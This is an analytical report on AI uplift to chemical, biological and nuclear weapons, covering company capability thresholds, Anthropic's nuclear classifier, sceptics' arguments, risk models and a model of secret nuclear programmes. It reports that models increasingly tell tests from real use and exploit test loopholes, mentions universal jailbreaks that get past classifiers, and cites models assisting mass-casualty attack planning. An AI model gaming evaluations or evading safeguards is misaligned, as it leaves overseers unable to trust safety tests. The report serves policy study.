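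Deterrence works on governments partly because they have territory, cities and leaders that an opponent can threaten. A small group may have none of these, and its members may be willing to die. Investigators may also find it hard to trace an outbreak to the people who caused it. If threats of retaliation don't work against such a group, it makes sense to focus on keeping it from getting the weapon.

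The strength of this argument depends on which AI systems small groups can get. 80,000 Hours thinks it less likely that terrorists or rogue states will have access to AI that can create new weapons of mass destruction, because large companies and powerful governments will probably control the most capable systems. But it also says a group might get around that control by tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions, stealing it, or downloading an open-weight model, whose developer has released its internal parameters for anyone to run.

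Researchers can also measure uplift to small groups. They can give two similar sets of people the same task, let only one set use an AI model, and compare the results, as a 2026 laboratory trial did with novices. They can repeat the test when a better model appears. They can't run the same experiment on deterrence, because no comparable pair of nuclear-armed rivals exists to serve as a control group.

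Developers can then act on the results by adding filters, limiting access or delaying a release, without waiting for a treaty. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to the second International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year, although most such efforts remain voluntary.

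Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, and that some exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous capability could therefore go undetected before release. Uplift is still easier to measure than a change in deterrence, but a reassuring test result deserves less confidence than it might have a few years ago.

### How company thresholds work

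Companies use capability thresholds to decide how to act on the results of these tests. A company defines in advance a level of capability it would consider dangerous, tests each new model against it, and applies stronger safeguards if the model reaches it. Anthropic calls its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI uses the levels High and Critical, shown here with their 2025 definitions for biology and chemistry.

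| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | **CB-1:** the model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known types of weapon | **CB-2:** the model significantly helps capable teams to make novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes |
| OpenAI | **High:** the model gives novices with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | **Critical:** the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process itself |

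OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at the High capability level. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development, because an extremely capable model could be dangerous even before release.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. The company treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. That classification does not mean Anthropic has seen a beginner make a weapon with Claude's help. Words such as "significantly" leave a lot to judgement, and a company may apply safeguards because it cannot confidently rule the capability out.

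Anthropic described its safeguards against this kind of risk in 2025. Classifiers, which are AI systems that sort content into categories, block dangerous exchanges as they happen. More powerful classifiers later check exchanges for attempts to get around the restrictions. Anthropic worries most about "universal jailbreaks", techniques that extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a dangerous field. It also exempts some users from the classifiers' restrictions, so safety depends partly on choosing those users well.

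The higher thresholds cover some intermediate risks. CB-2 concerns capable teams, and OpenAI's Critical level includes help to experts, so companies look for more than the "bomb in a cave". But both thresholds still concern what someone could build with a model's help, and the CB thresholds do not cover nuclear weapons.

### Anthropic's nuclear classifier

Anthropic has a separate safeguard for nuclear weapons, a classifier it announced in August 2025. It built the classifier with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear warheads. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the classifier separates potentially concerning conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

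NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous information out of Claude in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, at a classification level that let the company use it. Anthropic built the classifier from this list and tested it on invented prompts, and the NNSA checked whether the labels were right. The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Using invented prompts protected users' privacy and the NNSA's secrets.

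The classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and wrongly labelled the other 5.2 per cent as benign (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025). It did not flag any harmless prompts. Overall, it labelled 96.2 per cent of the prompts correctly.

The absence of false alarms in the test is only weak evidence that they would be rare in real use. The three percentages are consistent only if about 73 per cent of the prompts were harmful. In a test of 300 prompts, that would leave roughly 80 harmless ones. A classifier could get all 80 right and still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 4 per cent. Small error rates matter because almost every real conversation about nuclear technology is harmless. If users had 100,000 harmless conversations and ten dangerous ones, a classifier with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would raise 1,000 false alarms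 and nine or ten correct ones.

The classifier produced false alarms when Anthropic used it on real conversations. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged some users who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's own testers, who were using deliberately concerning prompts and did not know it was on. That is encouraging, but it does not show how well the classifier would detect someone who knew about it and tried to avoid it.

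In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, calls Anthropic's promise a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

Khlaaf is probably right that a model cannot repeat secrets it was never given, but it might still help a weapons engineer by combining public research or solving a technical problem. Anthropic's published results measure how well the classifier recognises a concerning conversation, so they don't settle whether Claude can provide that kind of help.

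At the end of October 2026, Anthropic still described the classifier as an experimental addition that monitors a percentage of Claude's traffic. The partnership's future is less certain. On 27 February 2026, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over safeguards (PBS NewsHour, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). The Department of Energy then began reviewing all its contracts with the company and its use of Anthropic's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026).

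The order has not ended all government work with Anthropic. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* reported in May that the National Security Agency, which is unrelated to the NNSA, would probably keep using Anthropic's models. Anthropic could run the classifier without the NNSA, but it would need another way to learn about new warning signs.

Other companies may adopt similar tools. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers. The forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes a programme to agree on nuclear and radiological threats, tests and safeguards. The paper's example of misuse is an attack on a facility that handles nuclear or radiological material. The forum publishes material from the programme only after careful review, because the information could help an attacker. This precaution is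 sensible, but it makes the work harder for outsiders to judge.

### What tests of individual users miss

An analyst who focuses on intermediate risks could accept that all these safeguards work and still think they miss much of the danger. For example, two rival governments might use AI to find each other's mobile missiles in satellite images, which would weaken second-strike capability on both sides. Every request would look like ordinary intelligence work, so a test of what one user can build would not detect the change.

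The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) helps show the gap by treating risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat covers who might cause harm, what they intend and what they can do. Vulnerability includes weaknesses in institutions and in how people work with machines, and consequence is the harm that follows. The report draws on workshops with more than 300 people and was funded by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology.

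An uplift test measures capability, which is only one part of threat. It does not measure whether officers trust a warning system too much (a vulnerability) or whether AI leaves them less time to correct a mistake (which can worsen the consequences). It also provides little evidence about intent. 80,000 Hours cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute finding that an arms race can become destabilising before anyone deploys the new AI, because a state only has to believe its opponent has gained an advantage.

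Inspections raise a different difficulty because a company can monitor conversations only on its own service, and a government's weapons laboratory could run a model on its own computers. Even on the company's service, a request to reorganise a plant's records would look harmless, and the company could not compare those records with the material in the plant.

Major assessments of AI risk can have the same gap. The report by Bengio and colleagues has chapters on biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks and loss of control. Its section on systemic risks covers jobs and human autonomy but has no chapter on nuclear deterrence. They deliberately limited the report to risks from frontier models, which is reasonable, but a reader who relied on it alone could easily miss the danger of a nuclear crisis.

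Companies could reply that they are responsible for their models, while governments are responsible for deterrence and inspections. A developer can find out whether its model helps someone make a pathogen and act on the result, but it cannot see a country's missile deployments or enter its enrichment plants. Companies could also point out that their higher thresholds already cover skilled teams, and that they should not neglect a risk they can measure just because they cannot measure another.

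AI companies could add that they can also influence governments by limiting what customers may do with a model. According to Salem, Anthropic wanted assurances from the Pentagon that the military would not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance, or to employ weapons, nuclear or conventional, without human involvement. One point of dispute was whether the military could use Claude to shoot down an incoming intercontinental ballistic missile. Conditions like these address how a state uses AI, which no test of an individual user can do.

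This is a good answer for the parts of the problem that companies control, but it is weaker where the government responsible for managing the danger is also the customer that wants fewer restrictions. The Pentagon insisted on access for every lawful purpose and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk when the company refused. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI announced that it would deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the agreement included human responsibility for the use of force, so the competition did not remove every limit. But it did show how hard it is for one company to hold out for stricter terms when the customer can go to a rival.

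## The case that AI changes little, or helps the defenders

Tests of what a user can build with a model measure only part of what a weapons programme needs. Some sceptics argue that the rest matters more: materials, a working organisation, practical skill and a reason to want the weapon. Other writers accept that AI could help a weapons programme, but think it could also help inspectors, guards and customs officers.

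### Skill and organisation

Sceptics can point to fissile material as a barrier to nuclear weapons, but their argument about biological weapons depends on the need for people with hands-on experience. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives the example of a Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed it and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff could not make the weapon until some of the designers came to work beside them, and even then they needed another three years of testing to adapt the process to their site. Production took five years, and the result still differed from the original.

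Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that no one person holds all the necessary knowledge. Some belongs to a team and tends to disappear when the team splits up, and some lies in how an organisation arranges its work. The measures that hide secret programmes also make it harder for their staff to learn from each other. AI can provide more written instructions, but an untrained user can't tell which are wrong.

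This argument applies to intermediate risks as well as to novices, because the people at Stepnogorsk were professionals in a huge state programme. However, they spent much of their time on trial and error, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that AI may help experts diagnose problems in their experiments. Saving the Stepnogorsk staff one of those last three years would have been substantial uplift, even though they would still have had to do the work by hand.

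The example is also old. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) records the objection that many claims about tacit knowledge rely on cases from the 1980s and 1990s, and that laboratory methods have become simpler since. The experts Righetti interviewed disagreed strongly. Some thought even a biologist with a PhD would struggle to recreate a virus outside their specialty, while others thought most novices could do it with online resources and courses.

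Part of the disagreement is about timing. Hiebert's *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism* quotes RAND's president Jason Matheny and his co-authors, who write that the remaining barriers "are falling apart". Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* reports interviews with biosecurity practitioners who think the barriers are still real. But even the most sceptical of them expected that AI-guided general-purpose laboratory robots could eventually make expertise much easier to transfer.

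### Possible and plausible scenarios

In *Possible Is Not Plausible* (2026), Arnold and Mauroni argue that US policy on unconventional weapons keeps following nightmare scenarios instead of evidence. Arnold has long experience in arms control, and Mauroni in chemical and biological defence. Secrecy and the small number of past attacks can make almost any scenario sound reasonable. Roughly, a scenario is possible if nothing rules it out, but plausible only if there is evidence that somebody has the means and a reason to carry it out.

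Their main practical worry is that officials will add AI-designed pathogens to the list of threats without adding money, leaving less for every other threat. The Pentagon's budget for chemical and biological defence has been largely flat for 20 years. Soldiers may then have worse protection against weapons that armies already use, such as chloropicrin, a choking agent that Russia has used in Ukraine.

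The mechanism makes sense, but Arnold and Mauroni don't estimate how much money AI scenarios have diverted. The budget was flat long before chatbots became a concern. Arnold and Mauroni also describe how expertise was lost as government offices closed and regular conferences ended, but fear of AI did not cause those cuts.

Arnold and Mauroni mainly dispute the claim that anyone with a chatbot can become a bioterrorist. They concede that concerns about AI and biotechnology "may be valid", but don't want these concerns to displace attention to existing threats before a proper threat assessment supports them. They think policymakers neglect current trends such as the Chinese military's rethinking of biological warfare. They and CNS both want more attention on capable states, so their positions are closer than they might seem.

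The 2003 invasion of Iraq is an extreme example of what can happen when officials treat a possible scenario as likely. The Bush administration feared that Iraq might pass weapons of mass destruction to terrorists, and went to war over weapons that did not exist, as Peter Bergen recounts in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center.

Bergen nevertheless thinks the danger from AI is real, partly because the warnings come from industry leaders rather than politicians. This is a weak reason, since a company can benefit from making its product sound powerful. He also cites a July 2026 study by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, in which a third of the 27 AI models questioned gave real assistance with making or planning a mass-casualty attack. The study is better evidence of what is possible, but it doesn't show that anyone able to use the answers wants to.

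### Why biological attacks are so rare

Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Attacks could be rare because people can't carry them out or because they don't want to, and AI matters much more in the first case.

There is good evidence that lack of ability constrains the development of biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with an estimated $1 billion and its own microbiologists, sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop and harmed nobody. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024), in an article sponsored by the US State Department, conclude that if biological weapons were simple to develop, more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded.

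But biological weapons are bad weapons for most purposes. As Olvera points out, an attacker can't control when a virus spreads or whom it infects, and vaccinating one's own side would give the plan away. Guns and bombs are cheaper and more predictable. Bergen notes that a gunman with no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016. The anthrax letters, which the FBI attributed to a US government biological weapons researcher, killed about a tenth as many.

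AI also makes these other weapons easier to use, so it may not change which one an attacker prefers. Bergen describes a 2026 study in which a Cambridge researcher interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group. They had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, but not to pursue weapons of mass destruction.

Governments have shown little interest in biological weapons either. Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), find that only about two dozen countries have had organised programmes since 1900, with at most ten active at once. Most programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. Only Japan has used biological weapons on a large scale in war, against China in the Second World War. Cross and Carus think the weapons' low military usefulness explains this limited interest better than any moral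 taboo.

The number of people with relevant training also suggests that motive matters. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet attacks remain extremely rare. But few of these people could make a weapon. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans could misuse a viral genome. One estimated 6,000 to 10,000 in universities alone, and the other 40 to 70.

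### How much does ability matter if few people want to attack?

Righetti's model gives a rough estimate of the annual chance that a lone actor causes an epidemic. It multiplies the number of people who could engineer and release a virus by the share who would try in a given year and the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic. The baseline estimate is 89,000 capable people and a 0.15 per cent annual chance of an epidemic. If AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, the estimates rise to 981,000 people and about 1 per cent.

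An elevenfold increase in ability therefore produces only a sevenfold increase in risk, because Righetti expects the people whom AI newly enables to be less likely to attempt an attack than trained biologists. Righetti also assumes that AI would double the share of these less-trained people who try. Without that assumption, the central figures imply that the risk would still rise about fivefold, so added ability multiplies the risk even though a shortage of motive keeps it low.

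These estimates are very uncertain and rely heavily on judgement. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15 to about 13 per cent a year. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower central estimates of 0.1 per cent at baseline and 0.6 per cent with AI.

Past rarity is also weak evidence about the future. The model's baseline implies roughly one such attack every 130 years, so even if the number of capable people had doubled since 2001, nobody would expect to see the difference yet. Even if conditions had stayed the same, 25 years without a fatal attack would not prove much, because if the chance of one were 11 per cent every year, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance of going 25 years without one.

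Sceptics can reply that people made similar predictions about gene synthesis and gene editing, and the predicted attacks did not follow. This is a good reason to doubt confident forecasts about AI, but it is less reassuring if AI and automation together remove a constraint that the earlier technologies left in place.

Righetti's model does not cover states, where ability and intent are harder to separate. A few people decide whether to start a government programme, and Cross and Carus accept that actual or potential capabilities can shape their decision. They describe scientific advisers who persuaded governments to start programmes with only a vague idea of how an army would use the weapons. If AI made a pathogen seem more controllable, a future adviser would have a stronger case for starting a programme.

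The historical count may also be too low. Western governments knew almost nothing about the extent of Japan's wartime programme, and US intelligence badly underestimated the Soviet one. Cross and Carus still see little reason to expect an arms race at present, but the small number of known programmes is not strong evidence that few exist.

### AI for inspectors and guards

In *Unleashing AI for Peace*, a proposal in Arms Control Today, Pan and Cheng (2025) argue that AI could do much more to prevent the spread of weapons. They also call the risks of misuse "real and numerous". They wrote soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful open-weight model. DeepSeek can't monitor or restrict how people use the model once they have downloaded it.

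Guards at a nuclear plant could use AI to simulate attacks or to search camera footage by typing a question. Customs officers could use it to identify controlled goods and suspicious buyers among large numbers of transactions. Banks already use machine learning to find illicit transfers. The IAEA could use AI to review footage from its inspections.

Pan and Cheng say the technology for these tools already exists, but companies have little incentive to build them. They compare the problem to pollution, a negative externality because it harms people who neither make nor buy the product. They propose a global tax on AI models, with higher rates for models that contribute more to weapons risks. Companies could offset part of the tax by funding nonproliferation work or building tools for defenders.

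An important weakness of the comparison with climate policy is that weapons risks, unlike carbon emissions, are not interchangeable. Carbon offsets can work because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. But if a company helps Japan screen its exports, that does nothing about a weapons team in another country that already has its equipment and uses the company's model to solve a production problem. Pan and Cheng acknowledge that these risks may be impossible to quantify precisely, which would make it hard to set the tax or decide what counts as a fair offset.

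Defenders may also benefit from AI later than attackers do. A weapons team can download an open-weight model on the day it appears, but the IAEA can't update its security guidance that quickly, as Pan and Cheng themselves point out. Pan and Cheng hoped the 2026 NPT review conference would encourage governments to adopt incentives, but it ended without an agreed document. Defenders are further behind in biology, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors who could use AI tools.

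### Lin's approach to costs and benefits

Herbert Lin's *AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that the effect of AI depends on the task, and that adding AI to an application does not necessarily improve or harm it. Lin was speaking to Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with disarmament, about how nuclear-armed states run their own forces, not how other states acquire weapons.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin gives six conditions that make a use of AI less risky. They lead to very different results for two possible uses:

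| Condition | Predicting when a missile part will fail | Recommending a response to an attack warning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have minor consequences | Usually | No |
| Businesses use something similar | Yes | No close equivalent |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | Perhaps a few minutes |
| People can check the output against facts | Yes, by inspecting the part | Often not, because it depends on an opponent's intentions |
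| The rest of the system works without it | Yes, with routine maintenance | Depends on the design |
| Something can limit the damage if it fails | Yes, repairs and spare parts | Very little after a launch |

AI could also improve human control of nuclear weapons. The US military continuously evaluates people with access to these weapons for problems such as debt, drug misuse and security violations. Lin suggests that AI could search the large amount of information these evaluations involve and flag cases for a human to review.

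Lin says the six conditions have no common scale, so he advises policymakers to look at how many a proposed use meets. That count can mislead them if they treat the conditions as equally important. A system that combines early-warning data might meet four conditions but fail the two that matter most in a crisis, the consequences of a mistake and the time for review. Lin gives the example of November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into an operational US warning computer. He thinks an AI system that relied only on the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack.

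Lin's list of possibly helpful uses includes planning that makes a nuclear strike more likely to succeed, such as finding better routes for cruise missiles. The country that owns the missiles may see this as a benefit, but its opponent will see a greater threat, so a government that considers only the effects on itself will miss part of the structural risk. Lin recognises that a rival's use of AI can be dangerous, for example if it helps locate submarines, but doubts that governments could verify an agreement to prevent such uses.

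### What would count against the sceptics

A successful attack would be strong evidence against the sceptics, but it would come too late to be useful. Arnold and Mauroni want evidence "beyond proof of concept" but do not say what would be enough. Righetti sets a more specific threshold for laboratory skill, which would be met if a controlled trial showed that AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to recreate a virus as complex as influenza. Such a result would seriously weaken the claim that a lack of tacit knowledge still holds novices back.

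To test whether AI helps skilled teams, researchers could ask experienced groups to move a harmless but unfamiliar process into a new laboratory, with and without AI, and compare how long they take. Stepnogorsk's staff faced a similar problem. If the groups with AI finished much faster and needed no visit from the original team, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument would be much weaker. She wants more research on what scientists can actually do with AI in their experiments.

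Cross and Carus list signs that a large government biological weapons programme might leave, including dedicated military units, training exercises and written doctrine. If these signs appeared in several countries as AI improved, it would be harder to argue that the weapons are too useless to interest governments. The claim that AI helps defenders would look weaker if inspectors and customs agencies adopted AI tools but did not find illicit activity any earlier.

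Evidence about terrorists' motives would have to come from records of their attempts. A University of Maryland database lists 581 attempts by violent groups and individuals to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to Righetti. If biological weapons made up a growing share of new attempts, lack of motive would be less reliable protection. But the US government stopped funding the project in 2024. Arnold and Mauroni report that the team still collects data but can no longer afford to maintain the database.

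## Does AI help states build nuclear weapons, and build them unseen?

A state that builds nuclear weapons in secret has to make a working weapon and avoid discovery until it is ready. AI could help with both tasks, but an AI tool that helps with one does not always help with the other. For example, software that improves a warhead design does not help hide a uranium enrichment plant.

### Where AI could save a capable state time

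Bajema and Zarka examined each stage of the nuclear pathway and concluded that AI mostly makes existing work more efficient and does not make nuclear weapons much more accessible.

| Stage | Where AI could save time | What still limits the state |
|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Fine-tuning enrichment, finding faults | It needs uranium, industrial plants and skilled operators |
| Design | Searching the literature, running simulations | Governments classify the important details, and experiments have to confirm the simulations |
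| Manufacture | Planning production, designing parts for 3D printers | Nuclear components are much harder to make than ordinary ones |
| Delivery | Improving guidance, predicting when parts will fail | The missile or aircraft still has to exist and work |

A language model can quickly collect and explain the published science of nuclear weapons. This saves a state with its own physicists some reading time, but its physicists already know most of the basics. They are more likely to lack classified design details, which a model trained on public text is least able to help with.

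Simulation could save more time because, as Allison and Herzog point out, engineers can increasingly use computers for work that once took long calculations or full-scale tests. Fewer tests would also give outsiders fewer chances to notice the programme. But a design that works in a simulation can still fail in an experiment, because nuclear processes are very sensitive to small errors. A new proliferator also lacks the past test results that a state with tested weapons can use to check its software.

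AI could also help a state find suppliers and forge convincing documents. But someone still has to sell and ship the equipment, and shipments leave records that investigators can search.

3D printers, which build a part layer by layer from a digital file, could reduce the need for such purchases. Allison and Herzog suggest that states could combine them with AI to make parts for enrichment centrifuges domestically and so get around export controls. This is probably the most direct way AI could help with fissile material. But the state would still need uranium and a plant full of working centrifuges, and the specialists Bajema and Zarka consulted doubted that 3D printing would be much use for the most sensitive components.

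Inspectors concentrate on fissile material because enrichment and reprocessing need large facilities or release traces that instruments can detect. Scientists can do the final work on a weapon in small laboratories, which are much harder to find. AI helps most with this final work, so the main chance to catch a secret programme is still when it produces fissile material, unless AI and 3D printing also make enrichment plants smaller or easier to hide.

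### New proliferators and existing nuclear powers

Bajema and Zarka expect AI to matter more to countries seeking their first nuclear weapon than to established nuclear powers, which have already refined their designs. But a specialised model needs plenty of accurate data, and newcomers have the least because the established powers keep theirs secret.

A state seeking its first nuclear weapons could try to steal the data. As nuclear-armed states digitise more of their weapons information, hackers using AI might be able to access it. The theft would make a specialised model much more useful, because its developers could train it on designs that are known to work.

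Existing nuclear powers have the data, computers and test results to benefit from AI, even if each improvement is small. Allison and Herzog also raise the possibility of a much larger change, a pure-fusion warhead. Today's thermonuclear weapons use a fission explosion to ignite the fusion stage, so they need uranium or plutonium. A weapon without the fission stage could undermine controls based on fissile material. Allison and Herzog offer no evidence that AI has brought such a weapon closer, so the possibility remains speculative.

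Allison and Herzog count about ten technically advanced members of the NPT that fall between these groups. These countries know the complete fuel cycle but have not built weapons. Lack of knowledge is not what stops them. AI might shorten the time between deciding to build a weapon and finishing it, which would leave other governments less time to react. The decision would still depend mainly on politics, such as whether the country trusted its allies to protect it.

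Even a capable state might struggle to use AI well. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery argues that states may find it hard to absorb new technologies into nuclear programmes. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is already so common that most states will have people who know how to use it, and compare these people to the Ukrainian drone racers who became the core of their country's military drone operations.

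The comparison is only partly convincing. A drone racer's skills transfer directly to flying military drones, but an AI specialist knows little about centrifuges. Bajema and Zarka note that institutions rarely put AI specialists and nuclear engineers on the same team, which can slow an ambitious project even in a rich state.

### A model of concealment and detection

Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of how AI might affect secret nuclear programmes, which they offer as a way to structure the debate, not as a forecast. Their 2025 article in *Risk Analysis* won a best-paper award from the Society for Risk Analysis, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI* page.

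The model divides technologies into two groups. Proliferation-enabling technologies, such as AI, 3D printing and simulation software, help a state build a weapon in secret. Detection-enhancing technologies, such as better satellites and sensors, help others find out.

Allison and Herzog assume that enabling and detection technologies improve in different ways. Companies develop enabling technologies continuously because they can sell them, so progress follows a logistic curve, which rises quickly and then levels off near a ceiling. Detection tends to improve in steps after crises. For example, the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 led to the additional protocol, which gave inspectors more access.

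The Relative Advantage Index, or RAI, is the gap between the two sides:

$$\mathrm{RAI}(t)=P(t)-D(t)$$

Here $P(t)$ is a proliferator's ability to evade detection at time $t$, and $D(t)$ is the international community's ability to detect it. Both use an invented scale. The proliferator starts at 20 and the detectors at 50, so the index starts at −30. A negative index favours the detectors.

The proliferator's ability grows along the logistic curve:

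$$P(t)=\frac{P_{\max}}{1+\left(\frac{P_{\max}}{P_0}-1\right)e^{-gt}}$$

The probability of detecting a secret programme falls as the index rises:

$$\Pr(D_t)=\pi_0+\frac{1-\pi_0}{1+\exp[\kappa\,\mathrm{RAI}(t)+\theta]}$$

States may also become more willing to try if they think they can escape detection. The annual rate of attempts is:

$$\lambda(t)=\lambda_0\left[1+\eta\,\sigma\left(\beta[\mathrm{RAI}(t)-\tau]\right)\right],\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

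Cumulative breakout risk, $R(T)$, is the expected number of undetected attempts over $T$ years. The model multiplies the rate of attempts by the chance of evading detection and adds up the results over time:

$$R(T)=\int_0^T\lambda(\mathrm{RAI}(t))\left[1-\Pr(D_t)\right]dt$$

Because $R$ is an expected number, it can be greater than one. The probability of at least one undetected programme in ten years is:

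$$P(10)=1-e^{-R(10)}$$

This $P(10)$ is a probability, unlike the ability score $P(t)$ above.

| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| $P_0$ | Proliferator's starting ability | 20 |
| $P_{\max}$ | Ceiling on that ability | 120 |
| $g$ | Growth coefficient | 0.23, 0.33 or 1.19 a year |
| $\pi_0$ | Lowest possible chance of detection | 0.10 |
| $\kappa$ | How sharply the chance of detection responds to the index | 0.4, or 0.6 with large detector upgrades |
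| $\theta$ | Shifts the index value at which detection starts to fail | 0 |
| $\lambda_0$ | Basic rate of attempts | 0.05 a year |
| $\eta$ | Largest proportional increase in attempts due to opportunism | 3, or 0 without opportunism |
| $\beta$ | How quickly that increase appears as the index rises | 0.10 |
| $\tau$ | Index value at which half the increase has appeared | 40 |

The article also gives a simpler detection formula without a minimum, $1/(1+\exp[-(\kappa\,\mathrm{RAI}(t)+\theta)])$. Its sign is reversed, so detection would become easier as the proliferator pulled ahead. The version with the minimum matches the article's explanation.

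### Slow and fast AI progress compared

In the "Limited AI" scenario, AI levels off at about the ability of a capable graduate student. Without this ceiling, the growth coefficient of 0.23 would double the proliferator's ability every three years. Detectors gain 5 points in year 3 and another 4 in year 7.

After five years the proliferator has about 46 points and the detectors have 55. The chance of detecting a secret programme is still about 97 per cent. The proliferator catches up when

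$$\frac{120}{1+5e^{-0.23t}}=55$$

which gives $t\approx6.27$ years. Detection then becomes much less likely. By year 8, the proliferator leads by about 8 points and the chance of detection is only about 14 per cent.

A simple calculation roughly reproduces the ten-year result. Without opportunism, states make an average of 0.05 attempts a year. Nearly every attempt before year 6.27 fails, and about nine in ten succeed in the remaining 3.73 years. The expected number of undetected attempts is therefore about 3.73 × 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.17, which gives a 16 per cent chance of at least one.

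In the "Transformative AI" scenario, the growth coefficient is 1.19, which would double the proliferator's ability every seven months if there were no ceiling. The proliferator overtakes the detectors after about 1.1 years. The same calculation gives 8.9 × 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.40 undetected attempts, and a 33 per cent chance of at least one. Even instant progress could not raise the number of undetected attempts above 0.45, because the rate of attempts stays the same.

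Allison and Herzog draw on the political scientist Vipin Narang's distinction between states that hedge, hide or sprint. A hedging state builds up civilian nuclear technology but puts off the decision to make a weapon. A hiding state builds a weapon secretly, and a sprinting state builds one openly and as fast as it can. If detection becomes unreliable, hedging states might take the opportunity to hide.

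Allison and Herzog also test a "moonshot" in detection, with upgrades of 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6. These could include AI-assisted monitoring and new satellites that detect heat. The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years, with the chance of at least one in brackets. "Disruptive AI" is an intermediate scenario with a growth coefficient of 0.33.

| | Limited AI | Disruptive AI | Transformative AI |
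|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector upgrades | 0.17 (16%) | 0.26 (23%) | 0.40 (33%) |
| Detection moonshot | 0.003 (0.3%) | 0.13 (12%) | 0.39 (32%) |
| Opportunism, ordinary upgrades | 0.17 (16%) | 0.36 (30%) | 1.44 (76%) |
| Opportunism and moonshot | 0.003 (0.3%) | 0.13 (12%) | 0.90 (59%) |

Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection can contain the risk if AI improves slowly or moderately. If it improves very fast, they think governments will reduce the risk more by restricting the enabling technologies or giving states fewer reasons to want nuclear weapons than by improving detection.

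### How much the result depends on the assumptions

The conclusion about very fast progress depends heavily on the two sides' maximum scores. Detectors can reach only 82 points, even after the moonshot, while the proliferator can reach 120. Without more upgrades, the proliferator will therefore eventually overtake the detectors in every scenario. In Limited AI with the moonshot, the proliferator has about 80 points at the end of year ten and would pass the detectors about four months later, so the moonshot's 98 per cent reduction in risk looks much less secure over a longer period.

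The results also depend on the starting gap. Allison and Herzog say they chose $\kappa$ to match an IAEA target of detecting about 90 per cent of significant diversions. But with a starting index of −30, their formula makes detection virtually certain, and a 90 per cent chance corresponds to a detector lead of only about 5 points. If the proliferator started at 45 points instead of 20, it would overtake the detectors in about nine months even in the Limited AI scenario. They say their results are stable when the starting gap changes by up to 20 per cent, but cutting it from 30 points to 5 is a much larger change.

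They assume that each of ten advanced states has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of starting a secret programme, which gives a basic rate of 0.05 attempts a year. They compare this with the number of secret programmes discovered since 1991, leaving out two that began earlier, which gives about 0.06 a year. The two figures are close, but the second excludes programmes that nobody found. If the true basic rate were twice as high, $R$ would also double.

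Opportunism is even harder to estimate. Allison and Herzog acknowledge that they based its values on plausibility, not past cases. They report that raising $\eta$ from 1 to 5 more than doubles the ten-year risk. The model also leaves out alliances and rivals, which a real government would consider.

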